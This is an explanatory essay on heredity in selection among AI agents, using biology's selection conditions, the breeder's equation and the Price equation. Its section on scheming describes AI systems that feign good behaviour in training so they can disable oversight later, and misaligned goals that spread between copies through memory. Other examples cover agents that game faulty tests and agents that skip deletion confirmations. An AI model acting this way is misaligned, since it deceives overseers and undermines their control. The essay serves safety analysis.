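# Heredity in selection among AI outputs and agents

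## Selection without gradient training and what makes a disposition last

Selection among AI outputs and agents means producing several candidates, comparing their results, and using some while discarding the others. Much of it happens after a model's training has ended. A programmer asks a model for five versions of a function and keeps one. A company tries several customer-service agents and shuts down the weak ones. These choices affect the immediate result, but it is harder to see whether they affect how AI systems behave later, because the model behind all the candidates may be unchanged. In animals and plants, selection changes later generations only to the extent that offspring inherit the traits that made their parents succeed. Some AI safety researchers now reason similarly about AI systems, which can pass on instructions, notes and code.

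### Weights and what surrounds them

A language model is a neural network, a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units. Each connection between two units has a strength, and these strengths are the model's weights. Nobody writes them by hand. In the description that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives, training algorithms adjust the connections when the model makes mistakes. The usual method is gradient descent. Software measures the model's error on a batch of examples, works out for every weight whether a small increase would raise or lower that error, and moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it:

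new weight = old weight − step size × slope of the error with respect to that weight

Training repeats this step a very large number of times on randomly drawn batches, hence the name stochastic gradient descent (SGD). In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not, and the same kind of adjustment makes rewarded outputs more likely.

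Once training stops, people can use the model millions of times without changing its weights. The context, which is all the text and other data the model receives when it generates an answer, varies between uses. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, counts instructions, tools, outside data and conversation history as parts of the context. A prompt is the part that somebody writes as an instruction, and a system prompt is an instruction that sets the model's role and rules for a whole conversation.

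The scaffold, which many engineers call a harness, is the software that assembles the context, carries out the model's tool requests, and decides when to stop. An agent is the model and the scaffold together, and Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats the pair as one unit for testing. Two products that run on the same model can feel completely different to use. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* attributes this to the choices built into the products' scaffolds.

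Memory is information that is stored outside the context and that the scaffold can bring back into it. Anthropic offers a memory tool that lets Claude create, read, update and delete files that persist between conversations. When Claude played the video game Pokémon, it kept tallies over thousands of game steps and could continue from its own notes after its context was cleared.

Memory alone can change an agent's performance. In the experiments of *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights attempted each task four times and received either a verdict on its result or a correction after each attempt. It improved with repeated attempts at the same task. But its first attempts succeeded about as often as they did without memory, even when it had already stored lessons from most of the other tasks, so the lessons transferred to new tasks weakly if at all. The feedback was also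 perfectly reliable, whereas in real use it can be late, wrong or missing.

### An everyday case

Suppose a company runs its customer service on one licensed model and tries twenty agent set-ups with different system prompts, tools and memory rules. Four of them include an instruction to look up the order before promising a refund. The company runs every set-up through each test case several times, since the same agent can succeed on one run and fail on the next. It then keeps the five set-ups with the highest scores and makes four copies of each to form a new set of twenty. If all four set-ups with the look-up instruction are among those five, sixteen of the new twenty contain it. The instruction's share has risen from 20% to 80% without any change to the model's weights.

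Engineering teams routinely do this too, though less mechanically. Anthropic advises them to start with 20 to 50 simple test tasks drawn from real failures. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* presents such a test suite mainly as a guard against regressions when a team changes a prompt or tool or upgrades the model. Both describe non-gradient selection, in which people or programs choose among outputs, agents or their parts based on results, and the choice does not itself adjust any weights.

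Suppose the same company has one agent write twenty draft replies to a complaint and sends the best one, a technique called best-of-n. The customer gets a better letter, but the next customer's first draft comes from the same weights and prompt, so it is as likely to be good as before. Both this case and the previous one involve choosing well among twenty candidates, but only the previous one changes what the company's agents will do next month.

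### Dispositions and how long they last

A disposition is an AI system's stable tendency to behave in a certain way in a certain kind of situation. For example, an agent may tend to look up the order when a customer wants a refund, or to report success after a failed test. A disposition differs from a capability, since an agent may be able to look up orders but rarely do it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same distinction when it defines alignment as a propensity to use capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms.

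A disposition also doesn't imply a particular motive. *From personas to intentions* defines a model's persona as its "relatively stable motivational profile across contexts", which is a stronger notion than a disposition. Two systems can share a disposition for different reasons and then behave differently in a situation new to both. Because dispositions belong to whole systems, the company's twenty set-ups can each have a different one even though they all use the same weights.

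How long a disposition lasts depends on where its cause is stored. A remark early in a conversation may shape an agent's conduct for the rest of the task and have no effect after that. A disposition can also end mid-task if the agent summarises its context and omits the text that the disposition depended on. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, summarises its history when its context is nearly full. The model keeps design decisions and unresolved bugs, drops redundant tool output, and continues from the summary and the five most recently accessed files.

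A new session begins with a fresh context, so a disposition lasts across sessions only if its cause is in something that later sessions also use, such as the weights, the system prompt, a memory file or a shared codebase. *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread*, an essay on misaligned values that spread through memory, makes its main distinction between the working memory of a single task and long-term memory, which persists across many tasks and possibly for as long as a model is in use.

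A disposition may or may not last when the company changes models. When the old weights go out of service, anything that only they produced is lost. Prompts and memory files can stay, but a new model may respond to them differently, and Anthropic expects teams to retune their prompts when they upgrade. Still, in staged experiments for *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) found that later agents, including some running on other models, could act on goals that an earlier agent had written to memory, in some cases after 100 unrelated sessions.

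Weights and memory files therefore cannot be ranked on a single scale of durability. Weights persist across sessions until they are replaced. A memory file can survive that replacement, but an operator can erase it in a second. *RADE* (2026), a proposed framework for running language models safely, treats this reversibility as the main advantage of memory, because operators can correct or delete an item without retraining anything. It would reserve weight changes for patterns that have proved stable, and use regression tests to check those changes.

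### The behavioural selection model

*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, published in 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gives a general account of how selection shapes AI behaviour. Its basic unit is the cognitive pattern, a computation inside the AI that affects what the AI does in some situations. A pattern's influence is roughly how much removing it would change the AI's actions. The central claim is that a pattern gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it causes gets the pattern selected.

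A coding agent in training might be rewarded for the number of tests its program passes, plus a score from a second model. If some of the tests are faulty, a pattern aimed at passing the tests, faulty or not, earns points that a pattern aimed at correct code loses. Other things equal, training strengthens the test-passing pattern at the expense of the other.

Other things are often unequal, so the account also includes prior likelihoods, which cover everything apart from selection that makes a pattern more or less likely to arise. These include what the model absorbed in its first stage of training, and may include the pattern's simplicity. Redwood Research loosely compares the combination of selection and prior likelihoods to Bayesian updating, in which a starting probability and new evidence together determine the result. For example, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning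 without having learned tricks that would have earned them reward, because they never tried those tricks during training and there was nothing to reinforce.

The account can also apply without the weight changes that the coding example depends on. In a comment on *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, its author explains that the causal formulation is deliberately more general than shaping by reward, and gives the example of a model that generates its own fine-tuning data. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, expects AI motivations to evolve during deployment through something like human cultural evolution, especially as memory and communication between copies of a model improve. It also acknowledges that the behavioral selection model leaves out reflection, an AI's own deliberation about what to pursue, which might be the dominant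 cause of its motivations.

For the central claim to hold while the weights stay fixed, something has to replace the weight update. In reinforcement learning, the update makes the rewarded behaviour more probable and stores that change where every later run of the model will use it. Without an update or a replacement, rewarding one output doesn't change the probabilities of the next. The candidates must therefore differ in something outside the weights, that difference must affect the results the selector judges them by, and later agents must receive it. These requirements are close to the biologist Richard Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection.

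"Gaining influence" also takes on a slightly different meaning here, because context can make a model act on one of its tendencies far more often without any change to its weights. A model might sometimes ask before it deletes a file and sometimes delete it straight away. If an agent saves a note that the user dislikes questions, and every later session loads the note, deletion without asking may become the rule. An engineer can check whether the note is the cause by running the same weights without it and seeing whether the old mixture of asking and deleting returns.

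### The bearing on scheming

Much of the interest in the question comes from concern about scheming. In this literature, a schemer is an AI that behaves well in training and testing because doing so wins it influence, which it can later use for its own goals. In Redwood Research's account, a schemer can earn as much reward as an AI that wants reward itself, or as one with several narrower aims that happen to fit the training tasks. All three may behave identically in training, but they could differ drastically in deployment, since a schemer has reason to disable oversight once it can.

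There are two well-known arguments about how likely training is to produce such a system. *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* quotes the first from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. On this argument, a non-schemer needs fairly specific goals to get high reward, whereas a schemer can get it with almost any long-range goal. In that sense there are more possible schemers, so, other things equal, one should expect SGD to select one. The essay replies that the same kind of counting would prove that neural networks always memorise their training data and fail on anything new, which is false. The second is the simplicity argument, on which a schemer's goal may take fewer weights to represent, leaving more for earning reward.

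Both arguments are about which weights training is likely to find. Even if the critics are right that training rarely yields a schemer, that does not directly settle what the finished system will pick up afterwards from files, prompts and copied code. Redwood Research's *Risk reports need to address deployment-time spread of misalignment* objects to safety assessments that assume an AI's motives at the start of deployment are representative of its motives throughout. A harmful goal might appear only on rare inputs that testers never tried, and then spread between copies of the model. The AI would then not have to deceive most of its auditors, because there might be nothing to find during the audit. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* adds that such a goal might need to arise only once. Redwood Research considers this the most plausible near-term path to consistently hostile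 AI behaviour, but quite unlikely for current models. Its one real example, a period in which xAI's chatbot Grok often referred to itself as "MechaHitler" on the social network X, is much milder.

The weights still affect what an agent writes down, how a later agent interprets it, and which notes either of them copies. A commenter on *The case for countermeasures to memetic spread* argues that if the weights of a current Claude or GPT model are held fixed, even a determined search would be unlikely to find a text that turns the system into a schemer. The commenter expects the faults that spread through memory to be mostly those that training has already revealed, such as sloppy work or cheating on tests. This judgement covers present models and plain-text memories, and the commenter allows that other kinds of memory could be worse. If the commenter is right, we can still learn something about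 deployment from evidence about training, though less directly than if nothing could change after release.

The thesis to test is that selection has a lasting effect on how AI systems behave only if something carries the selected difference forward. Copying can do this, and so can keeping a chosen agent in service. The carrier may also be outside the software. For example, a manager who picks the bluntest of several drafts every week may start asking for blunt drafts, and the manager's habit is then the carrier. Such examples also expose a weakness, because the thesis is empty if anything that turns out to matter can be called a carrier afterward. Testing it requires naming the carrier beforehand and predicting that the disposition will fade once the carrier is gone.

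## The three Darwinian conditions and what counts as heredity

Biologists have not settled on one wording of Lewontin's conditions for evolution by natural selection, but every version combines variation, heredity and differences in success. The versions differ on what offspring must inherit and on whether survival counts as success when nothing reproduces. Both differences matter for AI agents because companies copy some agents and keep others in service without copying them.

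### Four versions of the conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, listed three principles:

1. Individuals in a population differ in form, physiology and behaviour. Biologists call such traits the phenotype.
2. Different phenotypes survive and reproduce at different rates, so they differ in fitness.
3. Parents that contribute more to future generations tend to have offspring that also contribute more. In Lewontin's words, "fitness is heritable".

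The population will change as long as all three conditions hold. Inheritance can work through genes, other material in the cell, or culture, but it needs some mechanism. In the account of life's origin that Lewontin describes, the earliest complex molecules formed without using existing ones as templates. One molecule's success did not make the next molecule any more like it, so there was no heredity and no natural selection.

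The biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues created the missing condition in a test tube, using an enzyme that copies RNA, a chemical relative of DNA, from a template. Copying errors produced a variant that resisted a chemical inhibitor. With the inhibitor present, the variant doubled every 2.0 minutes and the original every 4.1 minutes, so if they started in equal amounts, the variant would make up about 86% of the RNA after ten minutes. A model's separate answers to the same prompt are like the molecules that formed without templates, whereas a prompt passed to the next agent is like the copied RNA.

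Lewontin's 1980 version requires the trait, rather than fitness, to be heritable. Individuals must resemble their relatives more than they resemble unrelated individuals and, in particular, offspring must resemble their parents. Godfrey-Smith's *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (2007) gives a reason to prefer this version. Suppose tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable. The next generation will be taller on average, even if height no longer affects reproductive success. Height evolves in this case because the offspring inherit it, even though they do not inherit higher fitness.

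The same can happen at the customer-service company, where the order look-up instruction spread from four of the twenty agent set-ups to sixteen. If next month's tests contain no refund requests, the instruction gives no set-up an advantage, but sixteen still have it.

Two further versions add requirements. In a 1986 book, the biologist John Endler required a consistent relationship between a trait and mating, fertility or survival, as well as a relationship between parents and offspring that is "at least partially independent of common environmental effects". Mark Ridley's 1996 textbook *Evolution* makes reproduction a separate condition and measures fitness by the average number of offspring. The table follows Godfrey-Smith's comparison of the four versions.

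| Version | What offspring inherit | Does survival alone count as success? | Does it exclude resemblance from a shared environment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewontin 1970 | Fitness | Yes | No |
| Lewontin 1980 | A trait | No | No |
| Endler 1986 | A trait | Yes | Yes |
| Ridley 1996 | A trait | No | No |

Endler and Ridley also try to exclude luck, by requiring a systematic link between the trait and success. Godfrey-Smith requires the link to be causal, so a trait evolves by natural selection only if differences in that trait are partly responsible for the differences in reproduction. This rules out traits that spread by accident or only because they accompany a useful trait. If the four set-ups with the look-up instruction also happened to open with a formal greeting, the company copied the greeting too, and it spread as far as the instruction though it had no effect on the scores.

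The causal requirement is important for predicting which dispositions will spread next time, but less important for predicting how long they will last, because the greeting stays in the same file as the instruction until somebody deletes it.

### What selection can do without

New variants don't have to arise at random. Some authors require randomness, but Godfrey-Smith doesn't, because selection can also act on variation that already tends towards improvement. Selection then explains less of the result. An engineer who reads transcripts of failures and rewrites a prompt to prevent them produces this kind of variation, and so does a model asked to do the rewriting. To find out how much selection contributes, the engineer can score a random sample of rewrites against their original prompts before selecting any rewrites. If the average rewrite is already much better than its original, most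 of the improvement comes from the rewriting.

It also doesn't matter whether a human does the choosing. Darwin explained natural selection by comparing it to people breeding dogs, pigeons and cattle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Selection* recounts. Godfrey-Smith considers the distinction between natural and artificial selection unimportant within biology, and notes that preference and choice play a large part in many natural cases too. A manager, a test suite or a customer's purchases can therefore do the selecting.

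Lewontin also drops the struggle over scarce resources as a condition for selection. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use still undergo selection if one divides faster than the other. Selection can likewise act on two agent templates that don't compete for computing power, as long as people copy one of them more often.

Whether selection requires exact copying has been disputed for longer. The biologist Richard Dawkins argued in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that selection over many generations can act only on replicators, which he later defined as anything of which copies are made. Sexual reproduction breaks up an animal's particular combination of genes, but the individual genes can pass through intact. The philosopher David Hull defined a replicator as something that passes on its structure largely intact. He distinguished it from an interactor, which interacts as a whole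 with its environment and thereby causes some replicators to multiply more than others. In Hull's terms, an agent's prompt file would be a replicator and the running agent an interactor, because the company copies the file and customers deal with the agent.

Godfrey-Smith (2000) replies in *The Replicator in Retrospect* that replicators are a common means of heredity but not a necessary one. A sexual population can evolve even if children differ greatly from each parent, as long as parents and offspring are more alike than randomly chosen pairs. In the later article, Godfrey-Smith adds that any fixed standard of similarity short of 100% would be high enough in some populations and too low in others. Bourrat, in *In What Sense Can There Be Evolution by Natural Selection*, questions whether selection can do without perfect transmission.

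Godfrey-Smith still wants a usable concept of a copy, and defines one causally. One thing is a replicate of another if the two are similar and the original's role in producing the replicate is responsible for the similarity. A photocopied page meets this definition even though the machine does the copying, and so does a duplicated prompt file.

The causal part of the definition excludes things that merely have to be present. For example, cells need certain enzymes to build proteins, including new enzymes of the same kind. A looser definition, on which a replicator is anything that can arise only near something of the same kind, would count these enzymes as replicators, so Godfrey-Smith thinks it is too weak. Similarly, a language model that writes the prompts for new agents must be present for any new prompt to appear, but its presence does not explain why one agent's descendants differ from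 another's.

Some inheritance has no clear replicator. A young bird hears a song, stores it in its brain, and later sings it to other birds, so the song exists both as sound and as a state of the brain. Human culture often passes through longer and more complicated routes, and Godfrey-Smith suspects that true cultural replicators may be rare. An agent's habit can also spread this way, as when one agent's conduct leads to a note, the note affects a second agent's conduct, and the second agent writes a new note in its own words. The habit can last through many such steps even if none of the original wording survives.

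### Heredity as a comparison

In his later wording, Lewontin requires less than exact copying. There is heredity for a trait when descendants resemble their own parents more than they resemble other members of the parents' generation.

Suppose four agents look up the order in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of refund cases. Each has one descendant, and the descendants' rates are 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%, respectively. None of them matches its parent, but the trait is heritable because descendants differ from their own parents by an average of 7.5 percentage points and from the other three parents by an average of 27.5 points.

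Now suppose all four descendants look up the order in 50% of cases. The average gap is then 20 points both to their own parents and to the other parents. It no longer matters which parent a descendant had, so selecting among the parents would have changed nothing in the next generation.

Comparing offspring with their parents requires knowing what the parents are, and agents may have none in the usual sense. *Evolution by means of natural selection without reproduction* (Papale, 2020) describes a biological model with the same difficulty, Joan Roughgarden's model of animals or plants together with the microbes that live in them. Hosts with more beneficial microbes multiply more. Their offspring and their microbes then go into separate pools, and each new host acquires microbes at random. A new host's microbes are no more like its parent's than like any other host's, but beneficial microbes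 still become more common.

Papale uses the model to argue that a population can renew itself and evolve without lines of descent between individuals. But the microbes do have lines of descent. A new microbe resembles its own parent, and this resemblance carries the effect of selection forward.

A company whose agents all draw on one shared store of notes is in much the same situation. If successful agents contribute more copies of their notes, and each new agent receives a random handful, then no new agent has a particular parent. The notes do have parents, so later notes should be compared with the notes they came from.

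### A thousand agents on the same weights

Suppose a thousand agents run on the same weights and all apologise before they answer a complaint. New agents based on them will also apologise. The new agents resemble their parents no more closely than they resemble the other agents in the parents' generation, because the shared weights cause all of them to apologise. By the comparative definition, there is therefore no heredity for apologising. There is also no variation in apologising, so selection cannot act on it.

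The definition alone is not enough when groups of agents work in different surroundings. For example, agents in the refunds department might look up orders because the department's complaint form displays the order number, while agents in other departments rarely do. If the company puts each new agent in its parent's department, the new agents will resemble their own parents more than they resemble the rest of the parents' generation. They pass the comparative test but inherited nothing, since any agent in that department would have behaved the same way. Endler's clause about common environmental effects excludes this case.

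An experiment can distinguish inheritance from the effects of shared surroundings. The company starts with identical agents and changes the prompt or memory file in half of them. It lets every agent produce descendants in the usual way, assigns the descendants to departments at random, and runs each of them several times, because a single run may be unrepresentative. If the difference between the two groups of parents reappears between their descendants, the descendants have inherited it. The company can then test whether the file carries the disposition by swapping the files between the two groups of descendants and checking whether the disposition moves with them.

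The next step is to put the same file into an agent that runs on another base model, with a control agent on that model that lacks the file. The control is needed because agents on the second model might behave the same way without the file. Suppose that agents on the original model look up orders in 90% of cases with the file and 30% without it, while agents on the second model do so in 88% of cases with the file. If agents on the second model reach 85% without the file, the file adds only three percentage points.

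| Model | With the file | Without the file | Difference due to the file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 90% | 30% | 60 points |
| Second model, which already has the habit | 88% | 85% | 3 points |
| Another model, on which the file has little effect | 33% | 30% | 3 points |
| Another model, on which the file works | 86% | 30% | 56 points |

A disposition can be heritable on one model even if it fails to transfer to another. The file may work only with weights that respond to it in a certain way, and as long as the company keeps those weights, agents that receive the file will still inherit the disposition. If the transfer succeeds, the disposition could outlast a change of model, as the harmful goals did in some of the staged memory experiments by Das, Tay and colleagues.

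Weights can also carry a selected difference without any further training. If the company's candidates run on several models and it builds all its new agents on the winner's model, the new agents inherit whatever distinguishes that model from the others. If the company used only one model, the weights would be a common cause rather than an inheritance channel.

### Keeping without copying

An agent can also stay in use without leaving any descendants. Godfrey-Smith considers a population with two types of individual, one worse at fighting off disease. Over some period, more of the weaker type die, so the stronger type's share rises even though no individual reproduces. He calls this culling.

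Suppose a company tests 100 agent configurations on 200 tasks. The worst solves one task, the next solves two, and so on up to the best, which solves 100. The average is 50.5. The company keeps the ten best, which solve between 91 and 100 tasks, and deletes the rest. The average rises to 95.5, and if the scores were accurate, it will stay there as long as the company uses those ten on similar tasks.

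But further culling can't produce a configuration that solves 101 tasks. If the company keeps only the best one, the average rises to 100 and there is nothing left to choose between. Making ten exact copies of each of the ten survivors would bring the number of configurations back to 100, but the average would still be 95.5 and the maximum 100. If each copy also receives a small edit that can raise or lower its score by up to five tasks, some of the new configurations may solve 105, and the next round of selection can start from those.

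Whether culling is natural selection depends partly on the definition. Textbooks commonly define evolution as a change in gene frequencies, and culling changes them. One reply is that the change must happen across generations, so we should wait for the survivors to reproduce. Godfrey-Smith finds this reply awkward because generations overlap in most species and there is no obvious moment when enough individuals have reproduced. The article's answer is that culling is part of natural selection but not sufficient by itself, and that there is no point in asking for the smallest part of the process that deserves the name.

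Others give persistence a much larger role. The philosopher Frédéric Bouchard argues that fitness cannot be only a matter of offspring. His main example is the quaking aspen, which he says succeeds in evolution by persisting and growing. Its root system sends up stems that look like separate trees but belong to one plant. The largest grove covers more than 100 acres, and groves can survive for thousands of years.

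Papale agrees that persistence can change which variants are common, but objects that it cannot by itself explain where new adaptations come from. A population that never reproduces will usually die out before useful mutations accumulate. The aspen avoids this because its trunks and cells keep producing new ones, which can inherit small differences. Papale concludes that the aspen does evolve, but by a kind of reproduction among its parts. The objection is weaker for software, which can become obsolete but does not age or die as organisms do, although keeping an agent in use does not by itself improve it.

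The biologist W. Ford Doolittle applies persistence to the Gaia hypothesis, which holds that living things help keep the Earth habitable. Dawkins and others objected that natural selection cannot have shaped the Earth, because there is only one and it has no daughter planets. Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, divide the persistence-based replies into two types. In selection by survival, some things simply outlast others. In sequential selection, a single system keeps breaking down and reorganising until it reaches an arrangement that lasts. An operator who repeatedly rebuilds a failing agent from scratch until a version runs without trouble gets a lasting result in a similar way, and the successful version need not contain anything from the failed ones.

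Doolittle has also developed, with Andrew Inkpen, the idea that a pattern can persist while the things that produce it change ("it's the song, not the singer"). The modern nitrogen cycle, for example, has lasted for about 2.7 billion years, although the species that carry out its steps have changed a great deal. Similarly, a company's rule that one agent must check another's work could persist through several replacements of the agents and models involved. This idea is useful for thinking about dispositions that belong to whole organisations, but researchers still have to find out what carries the rule to each new set of agents.

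Persistence can keep a population changed even when new members inherit nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from the philosopher Eugene Earnshaw-Whyte in which differences in survival alone bring a population to a new, stable composition. In a simple AI version, suppose equal numbers of careful and careless agents enter service every week, none of them based on existing agents. Operators remove a careless agent after two weeks on average and a careful one after ten. The number of each type in service is then proportional to its average stay, so careful agents make up ten-twelfths of the total, about 83%. If the operators start to treat both types alike, their share falls back to 50% as the older agents leave.

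In a response to Earnshaw-Whyte that Papale discusses, Pierrick Bourrat proposes widening the measure of heritability to include survival as well as resemblance between parents and offspring. The mathematics permits this. Godfrey-Smith's textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* explains that the Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, needs only some relation between earlier and later individuals, which can be persistence. An agent still in service then counts as its own descendant and resembles its "parent" perfectly.

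The claim that a selected difference must be inherited to have a lasting effect is true on this wider measure but false in the ordinary sense of inheritance, because the company with ten retained configurations changed its agents' average behaviour without any inheritance. For AI systems, it is clearer to distinguish retention from heredity because they call for different actions. Retiring the ten agents ends the effect of retention, but if people have copied the agents' prompts, the effect continues elsewhere.

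### When change accumulates

Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, uses a sieve to distinguish lasting change from cumulative change. When gravel falls through a series of ever finer meshes, only the smallest stones reach the bottom, but the finest mesh alone would give the same result. Similarly, cutting a fixed set of 100 agent configurations to 50, then 20, then 10 leaves the same 10 as a single cut would, provided that the scores are reliable.

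Arthur contrasts this with a search for a phrase of 23 letters. A person who guesses all the letters afresh every second would need about 10²⁵ years on average to find it. If correct letters stay in place, even a slow version that fixes the letters one at a time from left to right takes about ten minutes, because each of the 23 letters needs 26 guesses on average, for a total of 598 seconds.

Trying more candidates at once is a poor substitute for improving good ones over many rounds. With a billion guesses at a whole phrase, you can expect to find one about six letters long. A billion people making a billion guesses each would extend that only to about twelve. By analogy, if a good agent depends on many details that all have to be right together, starting with many more unrelated configurations will help less than repeatedly improving a few good ones. These numbers don't carry over to real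 prompts, which can get partial credit and have no single correct wording.

One person can do the search with fixed letters using a single row of letters, and Arthur concludes that cumulative selection needs neither a population nor reproduction. The conditions are that features vary randomly, that some states persist longer than others, and that variation stays below an error threshold, above which the process loses correct letters too fast to build on them.

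An engineer improving a single prompt follows a similar procedure, though the changes are usually deliberate rather than random. The engineer changes one instruction, runs the tests, and keeps the change if the score rises or restores the old wording if it falls. After fifty rounds, the prompt may be far better than the original, even though there was never more than one agent in service.

This is an objection to the claim that cumulative change requires offspring in the ordinary sense. Cumulative change in software still requires copying. Each new version of the prompt reproduces all the text that the engineer did not change, including the gains from earlier rounds, so it is a descendant of the old version even though it has no siblings.

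Persistence is therefore enough for a lasting change in how a company's agents behave, as long as the chosen agents stay in service or the selection continues. Cumulative change also needs new variation, and the new versions must copy most of what earlier selection preserved.

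## How much of a selected trait reaches the next generation

Most copies of an agent behave somewhat like the original, but not exactly like it. A rewritten prompt may preserve most of a habit, while a summarised memory file may preserve only a little. The effect of selection depends on how much of the trait is passed on, and animal breeders have a simple formula for calculating that effect.

### The breeder's equation

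A dairy farmer who breeds only from the best milkers can expect the daughters to give more milk than the herd did, but usually less than their mothers. The breeder's equation gives the size of the gain:

response = heritability × selection differential

*An Alternative to the Breeder's and Lande's Equations* (Houchmandzadeh, 2013) defines the selection differential as the average trait value of the selected parents minus the average of all the potential parents. It defines the response as the average of the offspring minus the average of all the potential parents.

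Suppose a company wants its agents to ask for confirmation before they delete anything, but they skip this step in 20% of tasks on average. Skipping saves time, and the company ranks its agents by how many tasks they finish. The agents it picks as parents therefore skip confirmation more often, in 40% of tasks, so the selection differential is 20 percentage points. If heritability is 1, the next generation also averages 40%. If it is 0.5, the response is 10 points and the next generation averages 30%. If it is 0, the average stays at 20% no matter how strongly the company selects.

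Heritability in this equation is the slope of the straight line that best predicts the offspring's average trait from the parent's trait. The four agents looked up orders in 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of refund cases, and their descendants did so in 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%, which gives a slope of 0.65. A difference of ten points between two parents therefore becomes, on average, 6.5 points between their descendants. If the company had kept only the top two agents, the selection differential would have been 20 points and the predicted response 13, for a new average of 63%. The descendants of those two actually average 62.5%, because the four points do not lie exactly on the line.

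To measure this slope, a company has to copy a few rejected agents as well as the winners, because otherwise it never sees how the rejected agents' descendants would behave.

Biologists also define heritability as the share of the variation in a trait that is due to genes, which must lie between 0 and 1. A slope can fall outside this range, as Godfrey-Smith points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*. It would be negative if agents that deleted files carelessly left warnings that made their successors more careful than other agents' successors. The population would still respond to selection, but in the opposite direction to the one selected for. The slope would exceed 1 if successors applied their parents' notes more widely than the parents had, so that small differences between parents became large differences between successors.

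Hill (2010), in *Understanding and using quantitative genetic variation*, explains that the equation strictly predicts only the first generation, because selection changes the genetic variation available to later selection. To predict further ahead, breeders assume that infinitely many genes each have a tiny effect, which Hill calls practical but biologically unrealistic. In mouse experiments by Hill and colleagues, these predictions fitted poorly for feed intake in one line but very well in another line whose body fatness changed fourfold. The assumption suits agents badly if one instruction in a prompt accounts for most of a habit, because little variation is left to select on once every agent has that instruction.

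A heritability of 0.5 also doesn't determine how long the gain will last. Half of the selected agents' extra 20 points may have come from their prompt files and half from passing circumstances, such as an unusually impatient group of test users. In that case, their descendants inherit only the files, and every later generation skips confirmation in 30% of tasks. Alternatively, all 20 points may have come from notes that each agent rewrites for its successor, with each rewrite halving the effect. The rate then falls from 40% to 30%, 25% and 22.5%, and is soon back near 20%. The company can find out which is happening by producing another generation without selection.

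### The Price equation

The breeder's equation assumes that heritability accounts for all of the loss between generations. George Price published a more general equation in the early 1970s. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner, 2020) derives it from definitions alone, without assuming genes or living things.

Let w be the number of copies that the company makes of an agent, divided by the average number per agent, so that w averages 1. Let z be the agent's own rate of skipping confirmation, and let Δz be the difference between its copies' average rate and its own. An agent with w = 5 counts five times in the next generation and an agent with w = 0 does not count at all, so

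new average = average of w × (z + Δz)

Subtracting the old average gives

change = (average of w × z − average of z) + average of w × Δz

Because w averages 1, the part in brackets is the covariance of w and z, which is positive if agents that skip confirmation more often get more copies. The usual form is therefore

change = Cov(w, z) + average of (w × Δz)

The covariance is the selection term. The other part is the transmission term, which captures how copies differ from their originals.

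The confirmation example fits this form if two of the company's ten agents skip confirmation in 40% of tasks and the other eight in 15%, for an average of 20%. The company makes five copies of each of the first two and none of the others. The average of w × z is then 2 × 5 × 40 ÷ 10 = 40, so the selection term is 40 − 20 = 20 points. If the copies skip confirmation in 30% of tasks, Δz is −10 for both parents, and the transmission term is 2 × 5 × (−10) ÷ 10 = −10 points.

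| | Heritability 1 | Heritability 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Selection term | +20 points | +20 points |
| Transmission term | 0 | −10 points |
| New average | 40% | 30% |

Frank (2012), in *Natural selection. IV. The Price equation*, derives the breeder's equation by splitting each parent's trait into a part the parent transmits and a part it does not. Selection favours parents that are high in either part. The gain in the untransmitted part appears in the selection term, and the transmission term cancels it.

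The transmission term includes everything else that changes the trait between generations. Frank's examples are a lightning strike and a new source of food. For a company, an upgrade of the base model would belong in this term. Every descendant in Price's version has a parent, so agents written from scratch need a further term, which Kerr and Godfrey-Smith have added. If eight of ten new agents are exact copies that skip confirmation in 40% of tasks, and the other two are written from scratch and skip it in 20%, the average for the ten is 36%.

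The equation predicts nothing until somebody supplies the copying rates and the differences between copies and originals, and critics call it empty for this reason. Van Veelen and colleagues compare it to the footballer Johan Cruyff's remark that to win you have to score one more goal than your opponent. Gardner replies that a child learning football does need to be told this, and that the equation is useful as a definition of selection rather than as a forecast.

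It does help with diagnosis, though. If skipping rises from 20% to 30%, the company may have favoured agents that skip, in which case it should change how it ranks agents. Or a model upgrade may have made every agent less careful, in which case the company should fix the upgrade.

### When the conditions hold and nothing changes

A trait may not spread even if it varies, parents pass it on, and it helps them succeed. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* gives two numerical examples. One of them, adapted from one by the philosopher Robert Brandon, concerns wealth. Richer people have more children, and their children are richer than other children, but children tend to end up with less than their parents had.

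The table below applies the example to agents that skip confirmation. The last column gives the rate at which copies skip it, or would if the company made any.

| Agents | Skip rate | Copies of each | Skip rate of copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 30% | 2 | 30% |
| 3 and 4 | 30% | 1 | 20% |
| 5 and 6 | 20% | 1 | 20% |
| 7 and 8 | 20% | 1 | 10% |
| 9 and 10 | 10% | 1 | 10% |
| 11 and 12 | 10% | 0 | 10% |

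Agents differ in how often they skip, and those that skip more get more copies. Skipping is also highly heritable. Godfrey-Smith gives the slope as 0.74 for the original figures, and the round percentages used here give 0.75. Yet the average rate is 20% among both the twelve parents and their twelve copies, four of which skip at each of the three rates. The average stays the same because the transmission term of −3.3 points cancels the selection term of +3.3.

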